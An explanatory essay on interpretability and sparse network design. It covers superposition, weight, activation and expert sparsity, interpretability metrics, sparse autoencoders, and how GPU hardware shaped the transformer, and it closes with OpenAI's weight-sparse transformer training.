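# Sparse and modular network architectures as interpretable alternatives to dense transformers

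## Why dense transformers are hard to read, and what sparsity could change

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these weights and the values they produce to try to work out how a trained network arrives at its output.

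Most transformers are dense, meaning that almost all of their weights are nonzero and take part in processing every word. This makes them hard to interpret. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast two responses. Researchers can train an ordinary network and untangle it afterwards, or constrain the network so that it is less tangled to begin with. The constraints usually mean fewer connections, fewer active parts or more separation between parts, and they tend to reduce accuracy or require more computing.

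### Inside a transformer layer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers, often thousands long, known as the residual stream. Each place in the list is a channel. A layer changes the stream twice, both times by adding to it (normalisation steps left out):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting values plus everything that earlier parts added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed.

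An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's stream, all of them short vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's stream. Each layer has many heads running in parallel.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately:

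MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, grids in which each entry is the strength of one connection. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron, which multiplies every channel by the matching weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through the function σ. The simplest choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. W₂ then writes the neurons' values back into the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

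Neurons are a natural place to look for meaning, because the activation function σ acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no operation that acts on each channel separately. One could rotate its axes and adjust the neighbouring matrices to match without changing what the network computes, so there is little reason to expect a single channel to mean anything.

### Superposition

Some neurons respond to one concept (monosemantic), but many others respond to several unrelated ones (polysemantic). Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to represent broad contexts, such as Python code. In the early layers, neurons fired on many unrelated word sequences, and the models represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of these neurons.

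The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. Their model compresses a list of concept strengths x into fewer numbers with a matrix W, and is trained to recover x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

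Suppose the network has to store three concepts in two dimensions. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart. The network reads out a concept by measuring how far the stored point lies along that concept's direction. Two directions 120 degrees apart have an overlap of −0.5, so if only the first concept is active, the readout is 1, −0.5, −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving 1, 0, 0, which matches the original values.

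If the first two concepts are active together, each has a readout of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third has a readout of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The network identifies the right concepts but halves their values. If all three are active, they cancel and every readout is 0. Three neurons, one per concept, would avoid the interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows the same effect in the matrix WᵀW, where the diagonal entries hold each concept's own signal and the off-diagonal entries, here all −0.5, hold the interference.

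The two stored numbers are also polysemantic. If the first concept points along the first axis, the first number is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for either of the others, so someone who saw only that number could not tell what it stood for.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the concepts are. If each of the three concepts occurs independently on 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens containing any of them contain two or more. If each occurs on half of all tokens, 57% do. Elhage and colleagues found a similar dependence on rarity when they trained networks to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as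 a pentagon. Without the ReLU to reduce interference, networks of this kind never stored more concepts than they had dimensions.

Real layers have far more than two dimensions. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Networks can also compute with overlapping concepts, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses is different from storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs, and when the inputs were rare enough, all the neurons became highly polysemantic. They suggested that an ordinary network noisily simulates a much larger and much sparser one. If they are right, building the sparse network directly is worth trying.

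Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and some researchers argue that the field has overestimated it. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since other work has produced them in networks with enough neurons for every concept. So giving a network more neurons would not necessarily make it readable.

### Three kinds of sparsity, and modularity

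Take a small MLP matrix with four neurons (rows), each reading four channels (columns):

```
 1   1   2  -1
-2   1   1   1
-1   1   2  -1
 1  -2   1  -1
```

If the token's four channels all equal 1, the rows sum to 3, 1, 1 and −1, and the neurons' values after the ReLU are 3, 1, 1 and 0.

Weight sparsity fixes most of the matrix's entries at zero for every token. Here one could keep the four entries with the largest magnitude, the 2s and −2s, and set the other twelve to zero. Activation sparsity leaves the matrix unchanged and limits the neurons' values, for example by keeping only the largest one on each token, which may come from a different neuron on the next token. Expert sparsity divides the neurons into groups called experts. If the top two rows form one expert and the bottom two another, a small network called the router picks one expert for this token, and only that expert is computed.

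| | Nonzero weights | Weights used on this token | Neuron values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16 | 16 | 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| Weight sparsity | 4 | 4 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Activation sparsity | 16 | 16 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Expert sparsity | 16 | 8 | 3, 1 (other expert skipped) |

The four nonzero weights in the weight-sparse version are wherever the large numbers happened to be, so the sparsity is unstructured. Sparsity is structured when the zeros follow a fixed pattern or fill whole blocks. A layer with experts is called a mixture of experts (MoE), and the weights it uses on a given token are its active parameters.

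The argument for weight sparsity is that it discourages a model from spreading a concept over many channels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading a concept widely uses up scarce connections. Activation sparsity limits how many neurons can jointly carry a concept on any one token, but it does less to stop the same neuron from representing unrelated concepts on different tokens.

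The argument for expert sparsity is about computation. Superposition helps when neurons are scarce, but Elhage and colleagues observe that the real constraint is the amount of arithmetic. Neurons for German text need not run on French text. If idle neurons require no computation, a network can have a separate neuron for each concept and gains little by making concepts share neurons. An MoE layer achieves this only partly, since it skips neurons in whole groups. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, add that the router filters the text, so each expert handles a narrower range of it. However, the weights inside each expert are still dense.

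A modular network is one whose parts have separate functions and few connections between them. In the small matrix, if the first two neurons read only the first two channels and the last two neurons only the last two, the layer would contain two modules. Sparsity alone does not make a network modular, because a network can lose most of its connections and still link every part to every other through chains of the remaining ones. Experts are not automatically modules either, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

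### How researchers measure interpretability

The field has no agreed yardstick, and each of the common ones can mislead in its own way.

Ablation replaces a component's value with zero, or with its average over many texts, to see what depended on it. Components are necessary for a behaviour if removing them destroys it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else. Ablation can miss a component that has a backup, because removing either copy alone changes little. Setting a value to zero may also put the network in a state it never otherwise enters, so that the damage comes from that unusual state. Using the average disrupts the network less, but it removes only the component's variation and leaves its steady contribution in place. Researchers can also paste in the value from a contrasting prompt. Gao and colleagues found that this can miss whole steps. For example,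 it misses the components that copy a variable name when both prompts in a pair use the same name.

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour, and its size can be measured using ablation. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quote should close a string. For each task, they ablated nodes by holding them at their average values, and searched for the smallest set of remaining nodes that still reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of residual channels. Circuit size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between them. The loss must be fixed for a fair comparison because a circuit that is allowed to perform worse can be smaller. The count also depends on the search method. Gao and colleagues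 learned which nodes to drop, and this found far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by estimated importance, so a large circuit may partly reflect a poor search. A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues treat size as a proxy for interpretability, and also interpreted several circuits by hand.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, beyond getting the same answers. Causal scrubbing is a demanding test of faithfulness. If two internal values are equivalent according to the explanation, swapping them should not change the network's behaviour. If a component is irrelevant, replacing its value with any other value it normally takes should not change the behaviour either. Few explanations come close to this standard. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely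 small, necessary and sufficient all at once. When a circuit does pass, the result covers only the inputs tested.

Other measures examine neurons one at a time or in small groups. In k-sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, researchers collect tokens with and without some concept, pick the k neurons that best separate the two groups, and train a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron, at least among the chosen examples. The result doesn't show what else would activate the neuron. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, a probe for politicians may pick out a neuron for politics in general if the examples without the concept are the names of other people, or a neuron for people if they are random words. They conclude that the method can't support firm claims of monosemanticity. A probe also doesn't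 show that the network uses the neuron it finds.

Language models can also write the explanations. One model, the explainer, takes passages that strongly activate a component and generates a label. Another, the scorer, uses the label to predict the component's behaviour on passages the explainer has not seen. The better the predictions, the higher the label's score. This method can label hundreds of components, but the results depend heavily on which passages are used. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons seem to respond to one thing at their strongest activations but respond more weakly to other things. A test that leaves out the weaker activations would miss this. Barez and colleagues worry more generally that the field rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

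### Sparse autoencoders, the main alternative to redesign

Most work on reading dense models leaves the model alone and trains a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on its activations. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Ideally, each remaining entry is a feature that stands for one concept. Given the two numbers from the triangle example, a successful SAE would return three, one for each concept.

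SAEs are attractive because the original model loses no capability. But an SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and it can't explain the part it misses. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when researchers retrain it from a different random start, and that 10–50% of features in a poorly tuned SAE may almost never activate. Some features also fail to activate on inputs they should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead.

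SAEs also require a lot of computing, since each layer needs its own. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but more elaborate, imitate the MLPs of all layers together. A set of these transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, took roughly 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. When such a transcoder entirely replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of prompts.

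Gao and colleagues also object that methods of this kind make circuits readable by hiding complicated computations inside features, so a circuit may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. In a weight-sparse model, the circuit consists of the model's own weights.

### What a GPU is good at

Transformers run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can exploit some kinds of sparsity more efficiently than others. The weights are stored in the GPU's main memory. To multiply two matrices, the chip copies rectangular tiles of neighbouring numbers into a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units, and tensor cores then multiply whole tiles at once. Gao and colleagues put the tensor cores on Nvidia's H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. Main memory can supply only so much data per second, so the tensor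 cores sit idle unless they can perform many operations on each tile. Scattered zeros waste much of this work. In a tile of 128 by 256 weights with one in a thousand nonzero, only about 33 of the 32,768 weights are nonzero, but the chip copies and multiplies all of them. Processing only the nonzero weights generally means giving up the tensor cores. Dense matrices don't have this problem, which gave them an edge in what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software.

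## How chips shaped the standard transformer

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available hardware and software, rather than an algorithm's own merits, have often determined whether it succeeds. If this is true of the dense transformer, its success is only weak evidence that more interpretable designs are worse.

### Neural networks before the GPU

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had most of what they needed for deep networks, including backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight should change. Different groups had invented it several times since 1963. Deep networks didn't take over until the early 2010s, and Hooker blames much of the delay on unsuitable machines.

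Most computers relied on central processing units (CPUs), which handle complicated instructions well but process them one after another and fetch data through a single channel to memory. A neural network's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which breaks down into huge numbers of simple, independent sums. Training a network with many layers on a CPU soon used up the memory channel's capacity. Engineers built specialised parallel machines in the 1980s, but designed most of them for LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to the rule-based AI popular then. Chips made for neural networks cost too much to develop without a consumer market to pay for them.

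Video games created a consumer market for GPUs, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The example is persuasive because the neglected idea later succeeded. The transformer's rivals have had no comparable success, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Large labelled datasets also arrived at about the same time as GPUs, so neural networks had been missing data as well as suitable hardware.

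### Processing tokens in parallel

Before 2017, the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it updates at each step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token. The network can't compute the 500th state until it has computed the 499th, no matter how many processors are free. Engineers can use the idle processors by training on many texts at once, but long texts take up so much memory that only a few fit.

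*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removes the recurrence. During training the whole text is known, so the model can compute the queries, keys and values of all tokens together and compare every query with every key in one matrix multiplication. It then blocks out the scores for later tokens, so no token can use information from those that follow it.

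For n tokens and d channels, the comparisons in an attention layer take on the order of n²d operations, and a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². The recurrent layer needs n steps in sequence, while the number of sequential steps in attention doesn't grow with the length of the text. For a sentence of 50 tokens and a width of 512, n²d is about 1.3 million and nd² about 13 million, so attention took fewer operations and was also more parallel. (These figures leave out constants and the operations that produce the queries, keys and values.) For a text of 8,192 tokens at the same width, attention's figure is 16 times larger than the recurrent layer's. This weakness mattered little at first because translation used short sentences.

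Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours and their larger one in 3.5 days, both on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The larger model's English-to-German translations scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several models combined.

"Attention Is All You Need" also gives an operation count for training each model. The larger transformer's count, 2.3 × 10¹⁹, is the same as that of GNMT, Google's earlier recurrent system, which had a lower translation score of 24.6 BLEU. The transformer's count is eight chips times 3.5 days times about 9.5 trillion operations a second per chip. A count calculated this way measures time on the chip, including time when the chip is partly idle, so it can't distinguish a better design from one that keeps the hardware busier.

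Hardware more clearly influenced how the transformer matches queries with keys. An older method, additive attention, passes each query and key through a small network with a hidden layer. The transformer uses the dot product, which multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the results. In theory the two methods need similar amounts of computation, but Vaswani and colleagues report that the dot product is much faster in practice because it can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. Additive attention had worked better when queries and keys were long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products then grow too large for training to work well, so they divided each one by the square root of the key's length.

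The P100 had no tensor cores, the dedicated matrix units that Nvidia introduced with its V100 chip, also in 2017. So the transformer suited GPUs before they had these units, and its advantage grew afterwards.

### Operations per byte

Whether the tensor cores sit idle depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, which take up 33.6 million bytes when stored as 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. Multiplying one token's channels by this matrix requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 33.6 million operations, so the intensity is about one operation per byte. An H100's tensor cores can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but its main memory supplies about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reaching full speed requires roughly 295 operations per byte.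 Reading the matrix takes about 10 microseconds and the arithmetic about 0.03, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time.

The remedy is to read the weights once and use them for many tokens. For B tokens and a square matrix of width d, the chip performs 2Bd² operations. It reads 2d² bytes of weights and moves 4Bd bytes of inputs and outputs, so

intensity = 2Bd² / (2d² + 4Bd) = Bd / (d + 2B)

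| Tokens processed together | Intensity at width 512 | Intensity at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 51 | 62 |
| 345 | 147 | 295 |
| 4,096 | 241 | 1,365 |

At width 4,096, about 345 tokens are enough to keep an H100 busy. At width 512, the number of channels in the smaller 2017 transformer, the intensity can never exceed 256, so no batch is large enough. Programmers can partly avoid this limit by combining operations and keeping the intermediate results on the chip, but the formula explains why GPUs run large batches and wide layers more efficiently. It also shows a difficulty for mixtures of experts, where each expert processes only a share of the batch.

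### Why layer sizes are multiples of 64

The GPU also affects the exact dimensions of a model. In *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024) found that matrix multiplications take about 68% of the running time in medium-sized transformers and 95% in large ones, so small inefficiencies in them add up. On Nvidia's A100, the tensor cores reach full speed when each dimension of a matrix is a multiple of 128 bytes, or 64 numbers of 16 bits each.

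Tile size adds a second constraint. Tiles work best at 128 by 256 numbers, and the chip computes a whole tile even if only a small part of it is needed. An output 4,096 columns wide fits exactly into 16 tiles of 256 columns, but one 4,100 columns wide needs 17. The A100 also has 108 processors that each compute one tile at a time, so a 109th tile needs a second round, which takes nearly as long as the first.

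Many familiar model sizes follow from these constraints. The MLP in Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of models, has three weight matrices instead of the usual two. To keep the parameter count the same, designers of such MLPs usually reduce the number of neurons from 4 times the number of channels to 8/3 times. With 4,096 channels, that gives 10,922.7 neurons, but the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 11,008, which is 86 times 128. Anthony and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who sped up a small GPT model by 25% by increasing its vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 50,304, the next multiple of 64.

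Designers don't always choose dimensions that suit the hardware, though. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has 2,560 channels divided among 32 heads, so each head has size 80, which isn't a multiple of 64. Several other teams copied these dimensions, including the makers of Pythia, a family of models that interpretability researchers often study. Anthony and colleagues found that changing the number of heads made the model 1.18 times as fast. They think teams kept the inefficient shape because borrowing a design is convenient and makes comparisons cleaner.

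The number of attention heads in a transformer is partly arbitrary, since a designer may have chosen 20 heads instead of 32 to suit the chip. This matters for interpretability because researchers often treat a head as a natural unit of analysis.

### The cost of remembering keys and values

A trained transformer can't generate text in parallel, because each new token depends on the one before. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache and reads them again for every new token. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128, each token adds

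2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes

or about 0.5 MB. The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last is the number of bytes per number. A conversation of 8,192 tokens has a cache of about 4 GB.

Larger batches let one read of the weights serve more conversations, but they don't do the same for the cache, because every conversation has its own. For each two-byte number in the cache, the chip performs one multiplication and one addition, which is again only one operation per byte.

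Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Shazeer tested this on a translation model with eight heads, widening the MLPs to keep the number of parameters the same. The time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Translation quality on the development data fell only from 26.7 to 26.5 BLEU, compared with 25.8 for a model with a single ordinary head. Training took about as long as before, which fits the explanation that reading cached keys and values had been the bottleneck in generation.

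In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) found that multi-query attention could make training unstable and reduce quality in larger models. They proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values. They converted an existing Google model, T5 XXL, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then trained it for another 5% of its original training steps. The table shows their results beside the cache sizes for the 32-head example.

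| Attention | Cache per token in the 32-head example | T5 XXL, seconds per sample | T5 XXL, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (separate keys and values) | 512 KB | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 128 KB | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query (one shared set) | 16 KB | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Eight groups gave nearly all of the speed with almost no loss in quality. Ainslie and colleagues caution that the automatic scores for summaries, which make up most of the average, are flawed. They also didn't train a grouped model from scratch for comparison.

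Sharing also makes the heads less separate. With 32 heads in eight groups, ablating one set of keys changes the behaviour of four heads.

### FlashAttention

Attention has another memory problem when it processes a long text all at once. For 8,192 tokens, a single head produces a table of about 67 million scores, which takes 134 MB. The head's queries, keys and values take only about 2 MB each. Standard code writes the table to main memory and reads it back, so the chip spends much of its time moving scores.

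Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this by never storing the whole table. For a token whose scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, attention computes

(e^s₁ v₁ + e^s₂ v₂ + …) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the values. The program can build up both sums gradually. It loads a block of keys and values into the small, fast memory, computes the scores for that block, adds them to the two running sums and discards them. It divides only at the end. (It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the sums to stop the exponentials from becoming too large.) The result is mathematically the same as before.

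The number of operations in FlashAttention still grows with the square of the text's length, but the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it runs two to three times as fast as standard code. Dao and colleagues observe that many earlier attempts to speed up attention reduced the number of operations but ignored memory traffic, so they didn't necessarily save time. An interpretable design that needs less arithmetic can fail to save time for the same reason.

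FlashAttention also makes interpretability research slightly harder. It discards the attention weights as it goes, so a researcher who wants to see which tokens a head attended to has to compute the weights separately, usually with slower code.

Engineers have kept rewriting attention code for new chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips roughly doubled the speed of the tensor cores, but the units that compute exponentials and the fast on-chip memory improved less. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), these became the bottleneck, and the fourth version of FlashAttention replaces many of the chip's built-in exponentials with polynomial approximations. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, then gained a further 7.3% on average across 24 test cases. A new kind of layer has had no such tuning, so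 an early speed comparison with attention will tend to understate how fast it could be.

### Designs that suited the chips badly

Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, are the best-known example of a poor fit with the chips. A capsule is a group of neurons meant to represent one object or part of an object, such as a face or a nose. Capsules for parts send predictions to capsules for whole objects, and a procedure called routing by agreement strengthens the connections whose predictions match. Researchers hoped the design would cope better with changes in viewpoint and be easier to interpret, since each capsule should stand for something recognisable.

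Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, used capsule networks to argue that the tools for AI research had become too specialised. Fast GPU programs depend on a small set of hand-tuned operations, which didn't include the main operation in their capsule networks. That operation ran reasonably well on CPUs. On GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, Barham and Isard got the best results by building it from operations that the software already supported, but this moved about a hundred times more data than necessary. Tools that generate GPU code automatically sometimes did better. One beat hand-written code after searching for about 17 minutes, but this was for only one of the many operations in a full network.

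This shows that capsule networks were slow to experiment with, but not that they would have succeeded on better hardware. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) offers a different reason for their failure. It argues that earlier studies had not compared the two designs thoroughly enough to support the claimed advantages, or identified which parts of a capsule network produced the reported gains. If capsule networks never had those advantages, slow code explains much less of their failure.

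Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how hard it is to move research code from one type of chip to another. They sampled more than 60 functions from each of three popular software libraries and ran the libraries' own tests on GPUs and TPUs. On TPUs, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least one test, and the most commonly used functions did no better than the rest. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX, a library that Google designed with TPUs in mind, had almost no failures, and 92% of its functions ran faster on TPUs.

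These figures probably exaggerate the slowdown for real projects, because the tests were very small and fixed start-up delays may account for much of the measured time. The library versions also date from 2022 and 2023. The failures are harder to dismiss, since a researcher with an unusual design may have to rewrite basic functions before being able to test the idea.

### Did the transformer win on quality?

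Chips clearly influenced many details of the transformer, since its designers gave speed as their reason for choosing dot products and shared keys. It is much less certain whether chips also led transformers to prevail over other designs. The main rival explanation is that the transformer was better and most attempts to improve on it failed for reasons unrelated to hardware.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this. They rebuilt dozens of proposed modifications in one codebase and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping the number of either parameters or operations roughly equal. Most modifications didn't help. Those that did mostly came from the same codebase, added parameters, slowed the model down, or were small changes such as a different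 activation function. Narang and colleagues suspect that many improvements depend on details of the software in which their inventors tested them.

Their results also help to separate quality from speed, because they report both:

| Design | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| Lightweight convolution | 4.07 | 1.989 |
| Switch Transformer | 3.18 | 1.758 |
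| Product key memory | 0.25 | 1.798 |

Lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a weighted average over nearby tokens, ran faster than the standard transformer but had a higher loss, so suiting the chip was not enough to make a design better overall. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a lower loss than the standard transformer with only slightly more arithmetic, but it stored about five times as many parameters. Product key memory, in which each token looks up a few entries in a large table, also had a lower loss but ran 14 times slower. Narang and colleagues attribute its inflated operation count to an inefficient implementation. This fits the hardware lottery's prediction that a promising design can look impractical because nobody has written fast code for it.

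However, the experiment has its own bias. Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for every design and ran everything on TPUs. They defend the fixed settings by arguing that a useful improvement shouldn't need delicate tuning. When they tuned one design, the Universal Transformer, only 2 of 25 new configurations beat their first attempt, and neither matched the standard model. Still, researchers had spent years finding settings that suit ordinary transformers, and no rival has had the same attention.

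Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested about 20 recent modifications at 1.2 billion parameters. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only two were reliably better than the baseline, and one of those failed to train at three billion parameters. The other, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and it raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by about 0.9 percentage points. They also found that loss can be a poor guide to benchmark accuracy when a modification changes attention. One variant had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline but scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks.

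Neither study covers the rivals that now matter most. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out linear attention and state-space models, two related families that bring back recurrence in a form that GPUs handle well. Linear attention removes the exponentials from attention, so a token's output becomes

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = q(k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + …)

where q is the token's query and the k's and v's are the keys and values so far, all written as rows. The sum in brackets on the right is a matrix of fixed size, and the model can update it by adding one term per token, as a recurrent network does. For a head of size 128 it contains 16,384 numbers. An ordinary cache stores 256 numbers per token for each head, so it becomes larger after 64 tokens.

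During training, the program splits the text into chunks, uses ordinary matrix multiplications within each chunk, and passes the matrix from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 128 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens needs 64 sequential steps instead of 8,192. But many tokens share one matrix, and only 128 keys can be perpendicular to each other, so in a long text the stored values interfere, much as concepts do in superposition. Ordinary attention keeps each token's key and value separate, which makes it easier to recall information exactly and easier for a researcher to see where it came from.

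Many designers now combine attention with recurrent or state-space layers. *Super Apriel* (2026) cites several such hybrids, including Griffin, which mixes recurrent layers with attention to nearby tokens, and Nemotron-H, which mixes attention with layers from the state-space model Mamba. In 2024 Mamba's inventors reworked it so that tensor cores could do most of the arithmetic. That supports Hooker's argument, since a rival to attention became more competitive once it suited the chip. However, the hybrids keep some attention, which suggests that attention also contributes to quality.

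The advantage may also reinforce itself. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a design that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, which can make its success look inevitable. The essay adds that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that optimising future chips for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time.

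### Whether interpretability played a part

Little evidence suggests that interpretability influenced any of these choices. Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring attention to recurrence: the amount of arithmetic, the number of sequential steps, and how far a signal must travel between distant tokens. They mentioned interpretability only as a possible "side benefit", and gave examples of attention heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Shazeer, Ainslie and colleagues, and Anthony and colleagues all judged their changes by speed and quality.

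It doesn't follow that chips kept a more readable language model from succeeding. Capsule networks are the closest case, but they processed images and their advantages were doubtful. A convincing example would be a readable language model that matches the transformer's loss with the same number of operations and falls behind only because those operations run slowly. Better chips or code could make such a model competitive, but they would help much less if the model needed far more operations to reach the same loss.

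## Weight-sparse transformers: training with almost all connections removed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which are among the most direct attempts to build a language model whose weights people can read. They wanted to know whether removing most connections during training would leave circuits simple enough to follow from beginning to end, and for a few simple behaviours it did. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense transformers to reach the same capability.

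The models are small, and most follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 8 layers and 2,048 channels. They process at most 256 tokens at a time. Gao and colleagues trained them only on Python code, which the team generated with two versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive code, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. The team hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but didn't test whether it helped.

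### The training loop

In each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, first adjusts every weight to reduce the error in predicting the next token. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix, using the same fraction for every matrix, and sets the rest to zero. The rule also covers the biases and the token embeddings, which are each token's starting values in the residual stream.

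A weight that has become zero can come back. AdamW still calculates how much it should change, and it returns if the change makes it larger than one of the survivors. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| After AdamW | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.49 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

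The third weight has replaced the second, so training finds out which connections to keep as well as what values to give them.

The network starts out dense. The number of weights it keeps then falls in a straight line over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. This gradual start helped substantially, but only when Gao and colleagues also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, as weights disappeared. They multiplied it by 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Between a dense network and the sparsest ones, which keep about a thousandth of their weights, this factor grows by √1000, or about 32 times. (The usual schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, which offsets part of the increase.)

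Sparse training tends to produce dead neurons, which never activate. To reduce their number, Gao and colleagues keep at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel. They aren't sure they would use this rule again, because it raises the loss and may keep useless neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic than it should.

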